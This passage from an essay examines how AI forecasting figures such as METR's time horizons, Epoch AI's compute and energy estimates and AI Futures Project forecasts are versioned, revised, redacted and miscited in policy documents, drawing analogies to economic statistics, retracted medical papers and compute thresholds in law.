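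Full copies become wasteful for very large databases that change all the time. In 2015 the Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, published recommendations for such databases. Under these, the database never overwrites a value, but adds the new one with a timestamp and marks the old one as superseded on that date. When a researcher extracts data, the system saves the query and when it ran, gives the query a permanent identifier, and stores a checksum, a short code computed from the result. Anyone can later rerun the query on the data as it was then and use the checksum to confirm that the result is identical.

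Epoch AI's database has a few thousand rows, so it doesn't need the stored queries. Saving a dated file each week would serve the same purpose. The rule against overwriting still applies, and following it would be enough to prevent silent revisions.

### Recording where a number came from

Provenance is the record of the data, assumptions, code and people behind a number. The World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a general model of provenance, in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a thing such as a dataset, a report or a single figure. An activity, such as a model run, uses entities and produces new ones, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Standard relations connect them so that a computer can follow the chain. For example, an activity "used" an entity, and one entity can be a "revision of" another.

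Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI contains most of what such a chain needs, though not in PROV's format.

| Step | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Adjustment for rounding in that figure | 0 MW | −34 to 34 MW |
| Adjustment in case it covers whole sites and not only the computers | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Adjustment for the accuracy of OpenAI's own total | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
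| Resulting power of the computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between Nvidia's sales and working chips | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Power needed beyond the servers themselves | × 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

A reader who disagrees with one step can change it without rejecting the rest. For example, Epoch AI gives a 10% probability that OpenAI's 1,900 MW covers whole sites, including cooling, which would lower the estimate to just over 1 million. A reader who thinks this is much more likely can see roughly where the estimate would move.

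Some of the estimates are simple enough to check by hand. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, Epoch AI divides a spending rate of $3.58 billion a year by the price of renting one H100-equivalent all year, at $1.95 an hour:

3.58 billion / (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The spending rate comes from press reports of Anthropic's cloud bills for 2024 and 2025. If both reports were a fifth too high, the estimate would fall to about 174,000, and readers could calculate that themselves without waiting for Epoch AI.

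A good provenance record also notes any interest that the supplier of an input may have in the figure. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 starts from a figure of 1.4 GW of data-centre capacity, taken from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI notes that a competitor's figure may be biased and uses a wide range, 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also notes that the memo puts Anthropic's capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI lists possible reasons, such as cheaper chips or growth late in the year, but does not resolve the discrepancy. An entry reading "source: OpenAI" would omit the possible bias, the range and the conflicting spending data.

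The hub's log starts with an initial release, but Epoch AI had already published related numbers. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at probably fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The hub's documentation names that post as its predecessor, but readers could trace the history more easily if the log began with it.

### Version numbers that carry a meaning

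Programmers often number releases by a convention called semantic versioning, which uses three numbers separated by dots. Developers raise the first when a change could break other people's programs, the second when they add a compatible feature, and the third when they fix a bug. They must not alter a version after releasing it, so even a small fix needs a new number.

METR's label "Time Horizon 1.1" breaks that last rule, because it covers the values from before the March correction and those from after it. A version scheme for estimates could borrow the three numbers with a different reading:

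- The first number rises when the method or definition changes, and readers shouldn't compare values across the change without a conversion.
- The second rises when the producer adds data under the same method.
- The third rises when the producer corrects an error.

Under this scheme, METR's releases in the first half of 2026 would have had these numbers, counting the original series as 1.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Number |
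|---|---|---|
| 29 January | New tasks and new software | 2.0.0 |
| 3 February | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.1.0 |
| 4 February | GPT-5.2 | 2.2.0 |
| 20 February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.3.0 |
| 3 March | Correction of the regularization error | 2.3.1 |
| 10 April | GPT-5.4 | 2.4.0 |
| 15 April | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5.0 |
| 8 May | An early Claude Mythos Preview | 2.6.0 |

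Readers could then easily reconcile a late February article that quoted version 2.3.0's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 with an April article that quoted the estimate from version 2.4.0.

Software is an imperfect model for numbering estimates. A bug fix gets the least conspicuous version number because users can usually install it without thinking about it. A corrected estimate needs more attention, because anyone who relied on the old value relied on a mistake. The version number therefore can't replace a log entry that gives the size of the change.

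How much the second number matters also depends on the estimate. Most additions to METR's series don't change the horizon of a model already in it, so a reader interested only in that model can ignore them. Refitting Epoch AI's index can change every score, so each refit needs its own version number and frozen file.

A single update to a forecast that mixes calculation with judgement often includes several types of change. For example, the AI Futures Project's April version included new data, METR's revised series and a lower requirement for an Automated Coder. A sensible rule would be to base the version number on the biggest type of change and list the others in the log. Forecasters could also use dates as version names, as the AI Futures Project's website already does. Dates are easy to understand, but they don't show why anything changed.

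### What economists do with revised figures

Government statisticians have been revising their published numbers for much longer than AI forecasters have. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate of economic growth about a month after a quarter ends, when many of the underlying surveys are still incomplete. It replaces that with a second and a third estimate, each a month apart, revises again each year, and updates its methods and definitions roughly every five years. It announces the dates long in advance, so users expect the changes and can tell a routine revision from the correction of a mistake.

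The last quarter of 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, had unusually large revisions.

| When the Bureau published the estimate | Growth of US output in the last quarter of 2008, annual rate |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | −3.8% |
| February 2009 | −6.2% |
| March 2009 | −6.3% |
| July 2011 | −8.9% |

Later revisions have brought the figure back to about −8.5%. President Obama signed a large economic stimulus on 17 February 2009, ten days before the second estimate came out. Judging the size of that stimulus by today's figure would mean using information Congress didn't have, so economists who study past policy use old vintages of the data.

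ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of economic data, stores each value with the date it became current and the date another replaced it. A user can therefore retrieve a whole series as it stood on any chosen day. The same layout would suit METR's time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 would have three rows: 4 hours 49 minutes from December 2025, 5 hours 20 minutes from 29 January, and 4.9 hours from the March correction.

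Statistical offices in many countries also publish a revision policy, which sets out when and why they will revise their figures, and some report how far their first estimates have typically moved. Producers of AI estimates could report their own typical revision with very little work. Across the seven models in the earlier comparison of METR's old and new series, the January release changed the 50% horizon by an average of 30% in either direction. That figure is rough because the seven models are a selection, but it would help readers decide how much weight to put on a new horizon estimate of 10 hours.

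The St. Louis bank archives figures that other agencies produce, so the record doesn't depend on each producer keeping its own. A university library or a research group could do this for AI estimates. Epoch AI already republishes METR's results, but its description doesn't match METR's. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* defines each model's duration as that of the longest task it can complete, whereas METR uses the length at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Epoch AI also describes about eight runs of each model on each task, while METR's page now gives six. An archive should therefore copy the producer's own description along with the numbers, and record the date it copied them.

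### When an input changes

When a source revises its estimates, forecasts that rely on them can become out of date. METR released its new series on 29 January 2026 and corrected it in March. The AI Futures Project adopted the series in its forecast of 2 April, 63 days after the release, but described the change only as a switch to version 1.1. The forecasters presumably used the corrected values, but readers can't confirm this from the version number.

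METR's horizons also reach forecasts indirectly, because Epoch AI includes them in its capabilities index, which the AI Futures Project has used. If the forecasters took METR's new values directly but used an index calculated from the old ones, their forecast would combine two versions of the same data. Software build tools avoid this problem by rerunning each step only after all of its inputs are ready. Forecasters can do the same by hand if they list each input with its version and the inputs used to calculate it.

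Not every upstream change justifies a rerun. The simplest forecasting formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed to reach a milestone. If METR lowers its estimate of the current horizon by 20%, the milestone is another 0.32 doublings away (log₂(1/0.8)), which makes the date about six weeks later at 131 days per doubling. A change in the doubling time applies to every remaining doubling. With 10.7 doublings left, as in Kokotajlo's April calculation, a change from 165 to 131 days makes the date 364 days earlier.

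Forecasters could therefore wait until their next scheduled version to include a correction to the level, but should rerun the forecast promptly when the doubling time changes. If they published these sensitivities with the forecast, readers could estimate the effect of a METR revision the day they heard of it.

Reports of OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026 show how a mismatch of definitions can carry over into published figures. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported on 29 September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue had reached almost $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion. The higher figure came from information that investors had received to help them compare OpenAI with Anthropic. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue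 and treat the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

Of the four reasons a published number changes, this was closest to a changed definition. The $70 billion was an attempt to calculate the figure on Anthropic's basis, and the mistake was publishing it without naming that basis. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that OpenAI has since given investors the lower figure for September.

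The mismatch may have distorted the growth rate more than the level. The September article reported growth of more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, which implies a starting value of at most $41 billion. In late August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI at just over $40 billion. If the starting value excluded the partners' share and the final one included it, most of the 70% came from the change in what was counted, and growth on a constant basis was closer to 20%.

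The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have used the $70 billion figure in any of its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues introduced their revenue method on 16 August, six weeks before the figure appeared, and the main calculations behind the November forecast start from other measures. Their method also tracks the revenue of the leading company, which in July was Anthropic, at about $65 billion.

Even if they had used the mistaken figure, the effect would have been modest. They found that the leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. Overstating revenue by a factor of 1.4 is therefore equivalent to 15 × log₁₀ 1.4, or 2.2 points, which is about two months of progress at 14 points a year.

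Another published number did mix definitions. You and Bye added OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's and got $105 billion, though the two companies count partner sales differently. If the ratio between OpenAI's two September figures also held in August, the total on Anthropic's basis would have been about $121 billion. Their growth estimate, a 3.5-fold rise since the start of the year, is less affected because a similar distortion applies at both ends of the comparison. It is still somewhat affected, because OpenAI renegotiated its terms with Microsoft in April.

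Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing power starts from electricity, so it doesn't depend on the revenue figure, but the same accounting question affects it. Epoch AI had to decide whether to count the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. It followed each company's accounting, so it excluded this computing for OpenAI and included the equivalent for Anthropic. Epoch AI says the decision could change the estimates by 10 to 25%. Because it recorded the decision, readers can allow for it when comparing the two companies.

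### Evidence that readers cannot see

Some evidence can't go into a public record. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data but kept the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

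*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the kinds of data METR saw, including training metrics, scores of unreleased models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for extending the trend. Mowshowitz also points out that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone. An earlier Anthropic document put the pace at about 1.7 times the old rate, and data from newer internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Revising an estimate after new data is ordinary, but nobody outside the company can test the models behind this revision.

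Redaction can also create two concurrent versions of a document. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just under 2 and included the possibility that the true value exceeded it. From that version's figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was consistent with the private estimate, but people who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was further from a doubling than Anthropic's own staff did.

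Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 has two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) published a separate review of each, with an appendix on how the two reviews differ, so readers can tell which version each review covers.

On 27 November Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redacted evidence. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to hand it over, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity doesn't rule out showing the material to a parliamentary committee in private.

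Byrne's narrow point is good, since Anthropic's stated worry is about competitors and a confidential copy needn't reach them. But a confidential copy would do little for forecasters. METR's assessment was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's November dates, and anyone who traces those dates back still can't read the redacted material.

METR and Anthropic could narrow the gap without publishing anything sensitive now. METR could publish a hash of the unredacted report, a short string computed from the file that changes if anybody alters a single character. If Anthropic released the full text in two years, readers could use the hash to check that nobody had edited it since METR wrote it in November 2026, though not that its conclusions are right. They could also agree on a date for reconsidering each redaction, because details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026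 will probably be much less useful to competitors by 2028.

### A filled-in record

The table below is a record for one estimate, METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5. METR doesn't publish its figures in this form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 4.9 hours |
| Interval | 2.7 to 10.4 hours (95%) |
| As-of date | Describes the model as Anthropic released it in November 2025; value current since 3 March 2026 |
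| Version | Time Horizon 1.1 after the March correction (2.3.1 in the proposed scheme) |
| Method | Logistic curve of success against human completion time; interval from a bootstrap |
| Inputs | 228 tasks; human times, with expert estimates for 29% of tasks; about six runs per task |
| Withheld | The content of about 85% of the tasks, which METR keeps private |
| Reason for change | Corrected error: a penalty had made the fitted curve too flat |
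| Previous value | 5 hours 20 minutes (interval 2.8 to 12.2 hours), from 29 January 2026 |
| Size of change | −8% |
| Link to the old version | METR's public repository of data and analysis code |
| Known users | Epoch AI's capabilities index; the AI Futures Project's forecasts |

The reason for the change is an inference, because METR hasn't published before-and-after values for this model. METR could have filled in that row with certainty on 3 March, when it had both sets of results.

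## Outdated and unannounced figures in policy

Few officials will open a record as detailed as the one above. Most read a number in a report or briefing, whose writer took it from a chart that someone else had made from the producer's data. Each writer has less room than the last, and the version, uncertainty interval and date are the easiest details to cut.

### From a METR estimate to a news story

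METR published its doubling time of 131 days in January 2026. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts with a mandate from the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report that used METR's data. Governments were to discuss the report in Geneva the following week.

| Where the figure appeared | How it read | What had gone |
|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 131 days (107 to 161), 50% horizon, models since 2023, version 1.1 | – |
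| The panel's chart | 6.6 months, then 4.6 months from October 2024 | Version, interval and success rate |
| The panel's executive summary | "certain software tasks", doubling every four to seven months | The date when the pace changed |
| GDN Online | AI's "task complexity", doubling every four to seven months | The limit to software, and length as the thing measured |
| UN News | Complexity of tasks "doubling every few months" | The number |

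The rates in the panel's chart come from Epoch AI, which fitted its own lines to METR's data and split the series at October 2024. That is why its recent figure is 4.6 months and METR's is 4.3. Both figures are reasonable. The speedup is given as 40% in Epoch AI's text and "almost 50%" in the heading of the panel's chart, while Epoch AI's rates before and after the split imply 43%.

The range in the executive summary, "four to seven months", did more harm. Its two ends roughly match the doubling times for two successive periods, but it looks like a margin of error. A minister's adviser who reads it that way will think the current doubling time could easily be seven months, when METR and Epoch AI both put it below five. Over a year, the time horizon would grow eightfold at four months per doubling and 3.3-fold at seven.

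The chart was also out of date when governments saw it. The Epoch AI analysis behind it covers models up to December 2025, when METR's highest estimate was about five hours. The science-communication group Globaia gives the longest horizon of spring 2026 as roughly 17 hours, just above METR's reliable range. The panel printed the report's month on the cover but did not give a date for the data.

The panel describes its report as a snapshot that needs "a commitment to revision", and plans thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page, the next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. If horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will grow fivefold between the two reports. Corrections to the original won't reach every reader, because other websites, such as the Italian site Agenda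 Digitale, host copies that won't change with it.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders asked for the International AI Safety Report at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts contribute to it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), was published on 3 February 2026 and relies heavily on METR's time horizons. It gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with 80% success, a figure taken from METR's original paper of March 2025.

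METR had released Time Horizon 1.1 five days before the edition came out. No team that sends its drafts to over 30 governments and international organisations can incorporate a release that recent. But the edition stated that the most capable systems succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours, and 80% of the time only when tasks are as short as 25 minutes. The two-hour figure matches METR's first estimate for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December, so the edition's figure was too low by a factor of two when it came out.

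Seven months was a good estimate of the doubling time for the whole period since 2019, and METR's new series still gave about six and a half months for that period. But it was a poor guide to the recent pace because it averaged over a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested several curves on held-out data. Three of its four measures, including METR's time horizons, showed that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best fit was two separate lines, and the break between them seems to have come with reasoning models.

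The choice of doubling time matters most in projections. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continued, AI systems could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Over four years, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 116 if it doubles every seven months and almost 2,300 if it doubles every 131 days. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated both the seven-month rate and the projection.

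Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than the current point on it, since it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. That is sensible advice about measurement error, and METR's slopes have held up better than its levels, but the outdated figure in the Safety Report was a slope. Fox's explainer gives a historical doubling time of around seven months and one of about 3.5 months since 2024, so a reader who follows the advice still has to check which period the slope covers.

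The report's writers have tried to shorten the gap between editions. In October 2025 they published the first of two Key Updates to the 2025 edition, explaining in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report". A Key Update is a separate document with its own date, so the older text stays intact for anyone who cited it. Each one covers only a chosen theme, and the first covered capabilities and their implications for risk. Numbers on other themes stay unchanged until the next edition, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a static snapshot, like all existing reviews.

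People can even get a report's date wrong when they copy it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources correctly dates its page for the *First key update* (2025) 15 October 2025. But its page on the *International AI safety report 2026* gives the publication date as 3 February 2025, which would put the second edition eight months before the first update to the first edition. The mistake was still there after an update in June 2026. It is obviously a typing error, but a researcher who copies the date will place the report's figures nearly three doublings too early.

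Government estimates also go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A later analysis by the institute puts the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks between 4.1 and 5.0 months, depending on which model is left out of the fit. That range shows how much the estimate depends on a single model, and the institute also notes that it has few human timings for its six longest tasks. A briefing that still quotes eight months for cyber tasks would understate a year's growth by a factor of roughly two or more.

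### The forecast of when training text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated when developers would use up the text available for training language models. It put the stock of high-quality text (books, scientific papers, news and filtered web pages) at 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training dataset in October 2022 had about 2 trillion words, and datasets were doubling every 15.8 months. Growing from 2 trillion to 9 trillion words takes 2.2 doublings, or 34 months, which gives August 2025. The low and high ends of the range give May 2024 and November 2026.

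The paper words this result in several ways. The abstract states that the stock will run out "likely before 2026", the list of main points gives 2023 to 2027, and the analysis concludes that it will almost surely run out before 2027 if trends continue. MIT Technology Review reported in November 2022 that developers could run out as early as 2026, which was a fair account of the paper at the time.

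In June 2024 Epoch AI's researchers published a new version with a new subtitle and compared it with the old one. They now expected developers to use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text trains models about as well as books and papers do, and that developers can train on the same text several times. The new forecast therefore dropped the separate stock of high-quality text. New evidence, a new method and a new definition all contributed to the change.

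Both versions have the same arXiv address, so a 2023 article that quoted "before 2026" and linked to the paper now leads to a text with a different title and a later forecast date. The article then seems to have misquoted the paper, and only readers who suspect a revision will look for the 2022 version. That version is needed to grade the original forecast, which comes due about now, but it is out of date as an estimate of when text may run out.

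### Watt-hours per chatbot query

For several years people have quoted 3 watt-hours (Wh) as the electricity that one ChatGPT query uses, ten times as much as a Google search. The figure is partly based on Google's 2009 estimate that a search used 0.3 Wh. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Multiplying the two gives 3 Wh, although the chairman was talking about cost, not electricity. That same year Alex de Vries, in the journal *Joule*, used an outside estimate that ChatGPT consumed 564 megawatt-hours a day for 195 million requests, or 2.9 Wh each.

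Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated in February 2025 that a typical query to GPT-4o uses about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the older 3 Wh estimate. It assumed that an answer of about 500 tokens (word fragments) takes some 10^14 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 a second at its peak, and Epoch AI assumed it would reach a tenth of that, so the answer takes one second. The chip and its share of the server and cooling draw about 1,050 watts, which over one second is 1,050 / 3,600, or 0.29 Wh. Epoch AI attributed the gap partly to better models and chips, which had made the older figure out of date, and partly to that estimate's assumption of very long answers, which had made it too high from the start.

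More figures followed, and they don't measure the same thing. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed a real number but noted how much was missing. Altman's statement doesn't define an average query or name a model. Google then published a figure of 0.24 Wh for Gemini. In July 2026 *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave a new figure from Epoch AI.

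| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 3 Wh | A ChatGPT request, from an estimate of total server use |
| February 2025 | 0.3 Wh | A typical GPT-4o query, running the model only |
| June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | OpenAI's "average query" |
| August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | The median text prompt to Gemini |
| July 2026 | 0.6 Wh | A 100-word message to a free chatbot, with a share of the energy spent developing the model |

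The July figure in this table includes development, which the February figure left out, so the two can't be compared directly. A careless reader could wrongly report that Epoch AI had doubled its estimate, or that chatbots had become half as efficient.

The old figure of about 3 Wh per query is still in use. In August 2026, Global Footprint Network, which calculates how much of nature's capacity people use, asked for help checking an estimate of AI's energy use in *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026). It worried that its estimate might be too low, because de Vries's study from three years earlier suggested about ten times as much. Its baseline of 2 kilowatt-hours a month would cover about 220 queries a day at 0.3 Wh each, or 22 at 3 Wh.

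Asking in public was a good way to handle the conflict, but the organisation treated the gap between the two estimates as uncertainty about one quantity, when much of it comes from the age of the older estimate. The organisation also reported that its newer figures, 0.24 Wh for Gemini and 0.3 to 0.34 Wh for "ChatGPT / Claude", came from Gemini or ChatGPT. The upper end of that range matches Altman's figure for ChatGPT, which had somehow been extended to another company's product. When a chatbot passes on a figure without its source, the reader also loses the version, date and definition.

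### Few silent revisions, many old citations

All of these revisions were public. METR announced its new series, Epoch AI explained its new forecast, and both old energy estimates are still available. The problems arose because people quoted an old number after it had been revised, or quoted the new one without saying what it covered.

There are few documented cases of AI forecasting estimates being revised without notice. The closest examples are Lifland's unannounced change to a forecast on the AI Futures Project's website and METR's March correction, which it noted in one line. Epoch AI's compute database may contain others, since its log doesn't list changed values.

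A low count of silent revisions is weak evidence that they are rare, because only people who kept the old copy can catch one. In *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature*, René Aquarius and colleagues collected 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024, that publishers had later changed without a correction note. They knew of no earlier study that had documented the practice. They collected cases that they or other readers had spotted, so they couldn't estimate how common such changes are.

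Citations of old figures are easier to count, and the best counts in medicine are for retracted papers, which journals have formally withdrawn. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 7,813 retracted papers in the PubMed database and the sentences that cited them. Of 13,252 such sentences written after the retraction, only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged it. Authors described the papers in much the same way before and after retraction. Citations of the older retracted papers did eventually die out.

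Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) followed citations of a single 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids for lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008 because the data were false. They could check the wording of 112 citations made between the retraction and 2019, and 107 didn't mention the retraction. They also found papers that cited these papers and repeated the false findings without citing the trial itself, so a reader who looked up every reference would never see the retraction notice.

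Errors of this kind reach official advice. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled results from retracted trials. When they recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials, the statistical significance changed in 16% and the direction of the effect reversed in 8.4%. Reviews with distorted conclusions had informed 157 clinical guidelines.

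Quoting METR's seven-month doubling time does less harm than citing a retracted paper, because the figure was right for its period, while the paper was wrong when it appeared. But a retraction comes with a formal notice, a warning on the journal's page and a flag in the main databases. If only one in 20 passages citing a retracted paper takes account of the retraction despite these warnings, a line in a change log won't reach many of the people who quote a time horizon.

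### Numbers written into rules

A figure in a law lasts longer than one in a briefing because it stays until somebody amends the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

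Legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, when very few models were above it. Two trends have since made it less accurate, in opposite directions. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training at about 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold, so it now also covers models well behind the leaders. Training has also become more efficient, by two to six times a year according to Bengio and colleagues, or 8 to 216 times over three years. Training a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover in 2023 could now take about 5 × 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, which it outperforms on a range of tests.

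The Act lets the Commission change the threshold, or add other benchmarks and indicators, through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission must use this power "when necessary" to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, but the Act sets no dates for checking them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. In July 2025 it published guidelines that left the threshold at 10^25, explained which computation counts towards it, and added 10^23 as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

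The law could instead refer to a living estimate, for example "any model above 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index". That would track capability more closely than training compute does, but revisions to the index could change which models the law covers. OpenAI's o3 went from about 144 in the launch version to almost 147 in the next, so OpenAI would have acquired legal duties because a research group in another country had revised a calculation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists its switch to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026 as one of several items that week. Under such a law, that switch would have moved a legal threshold with no consultation, no right of appeal and no way for a parliament to object.

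Laws in other fields do refer to figures that change over time, but with more safeguards. US pensions rise each year with a consumer price index that a government agency calculates under published rules. In 2000 the agency found an error in the index that had made the December 1999 increase 2.4% instead of 2.5%, and Congress passed a law to compensate pensioners. Federal agencies may also refer to outside publications in their regulations, such as an engineering body's standards, but the reference covers only the approved edition. If the engineering body revises its standard, the legal requirement stays the same until the agency adopts the new edition.

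A dated reference of that kind seems the best model for AI rules. It gives companies a fixed number to rely on and leaves the decision to change it with a public body. Updates may come late, but a mandatory review can limit the delay. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires a state department to assess every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating. The EU's procedure would work better with such a schedule. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, they more than double during the six months in which Parliament and the Council may object.

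### A private index in a safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy ties a threshold to an estimate that is updated over time. The threshold is twice the earlier rate of progress, and METR measured the current rate on Anthropic's own edition of the capabilities index, as Globaia also notes. Because the threshold is a ratio, changing the index's anchors wouldn't affect it.

The choice of models can still affect the result. According to Globaia, the figure in Anthropic's system card (a document released with a model) uses models up to Claude Haiku 5.5, while METR's higher figure includes newer, unreleased ones. Both describe Anthropic's pace on the same scale, so a reader who sees only "Anthropic's rate of progress" can't tell which figure is meant.

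Outsiders can't recalculate the score on Anthropic's version of the index because most of its benchmarks are internal. Anthropic therefore maintains the measure used for a threshold that limits its own conduct. METR's access to internal data partly addresses this problem. Publishing a versioned list of the benchmarks, even without the questions, would at least show when Anthropic changed the set. Epoch AI replaced the method behind the public index the day before METR published its assessment. That week, "the capabilities index" could mean the old public scale, the new public scale or Anthropic's.

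### Do visible revisions cost trust?

Producers may fear that announcing each change makes them look unreliable. They have some reason to, because some newspapers covered the AI Futures Project's January 2026 update as a retreat. If officials conclude that the estimates change too often to be worth using, they may go back to working without any.

Experiments partly support this worry. In five US survey experiments on reactions to COVID-19 models, Kreps and Kriner (2020) found that playing down the models' uncertainty raised public support in the short term, but later reversals in the projections weakened that effect and could even reduce trust in science. Wingen, Berkessel and Englich (2020) found that people trusted psychology less after learning how often its findings had failed to replicate. Explaining the failures or describing reforms didn't significantly restore that trust.

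Other results are more encouraging. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, to compare reactions to numbers with and without a stated range. A numerical range made readers see the number as less certain, but only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults about scientists whose findings had failed to hold up. People judged the scientists more by how they responded to the new evidence than by whether the original finding was right.

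These studies measured the general public's immediate reactions, and none dealt with AI estimates. Officials who use a number repeatedly may react differently, just as economists treat revisions to national output as routine. Still, the results fairly consistently suggest that reversing a number presented as certain damages the producer's reputation, while giving a range does little damage. A producer that from the start publishes an interval wide enough to reflect its uncertainty will have fewer revisions that look like reversals. This is a reason to be more open about uncertainty, but it doesn't justify hiding corrections, which protects a producer's reputation only until someone compares two copies.

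### What producers and citing bodies can do

Producers have most control over what people copy. Charts spread without their captions, so producers should print the version, the data date and the interval inside the image. Epoch AI and METR could also put a citation beside every headline figure. METR's page already lets careful writers name the version, but a sentence to copy would help those in a hurry. It might read: "The 50% time horizon of leading models released since 2023 has doubled every 131 days (107 to 161; METR, Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026)." That is about as long as the sentence in the UN panel's summary, and it includes the version, date and interval.

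Producers could also keep a list of the official documents that use their figures and write to the authors when a figure changes by more than a set amount. METR, Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project would each have perhaps a few dozen documents to track. The evidence on retractions suggests that a direct message would work better than a notice on a page that few people revisit.

Bodies that cite the figures could adopt a few habits at little cost:

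- Take the figure from its producer, even when a newer chart by someone else looks more convenient.
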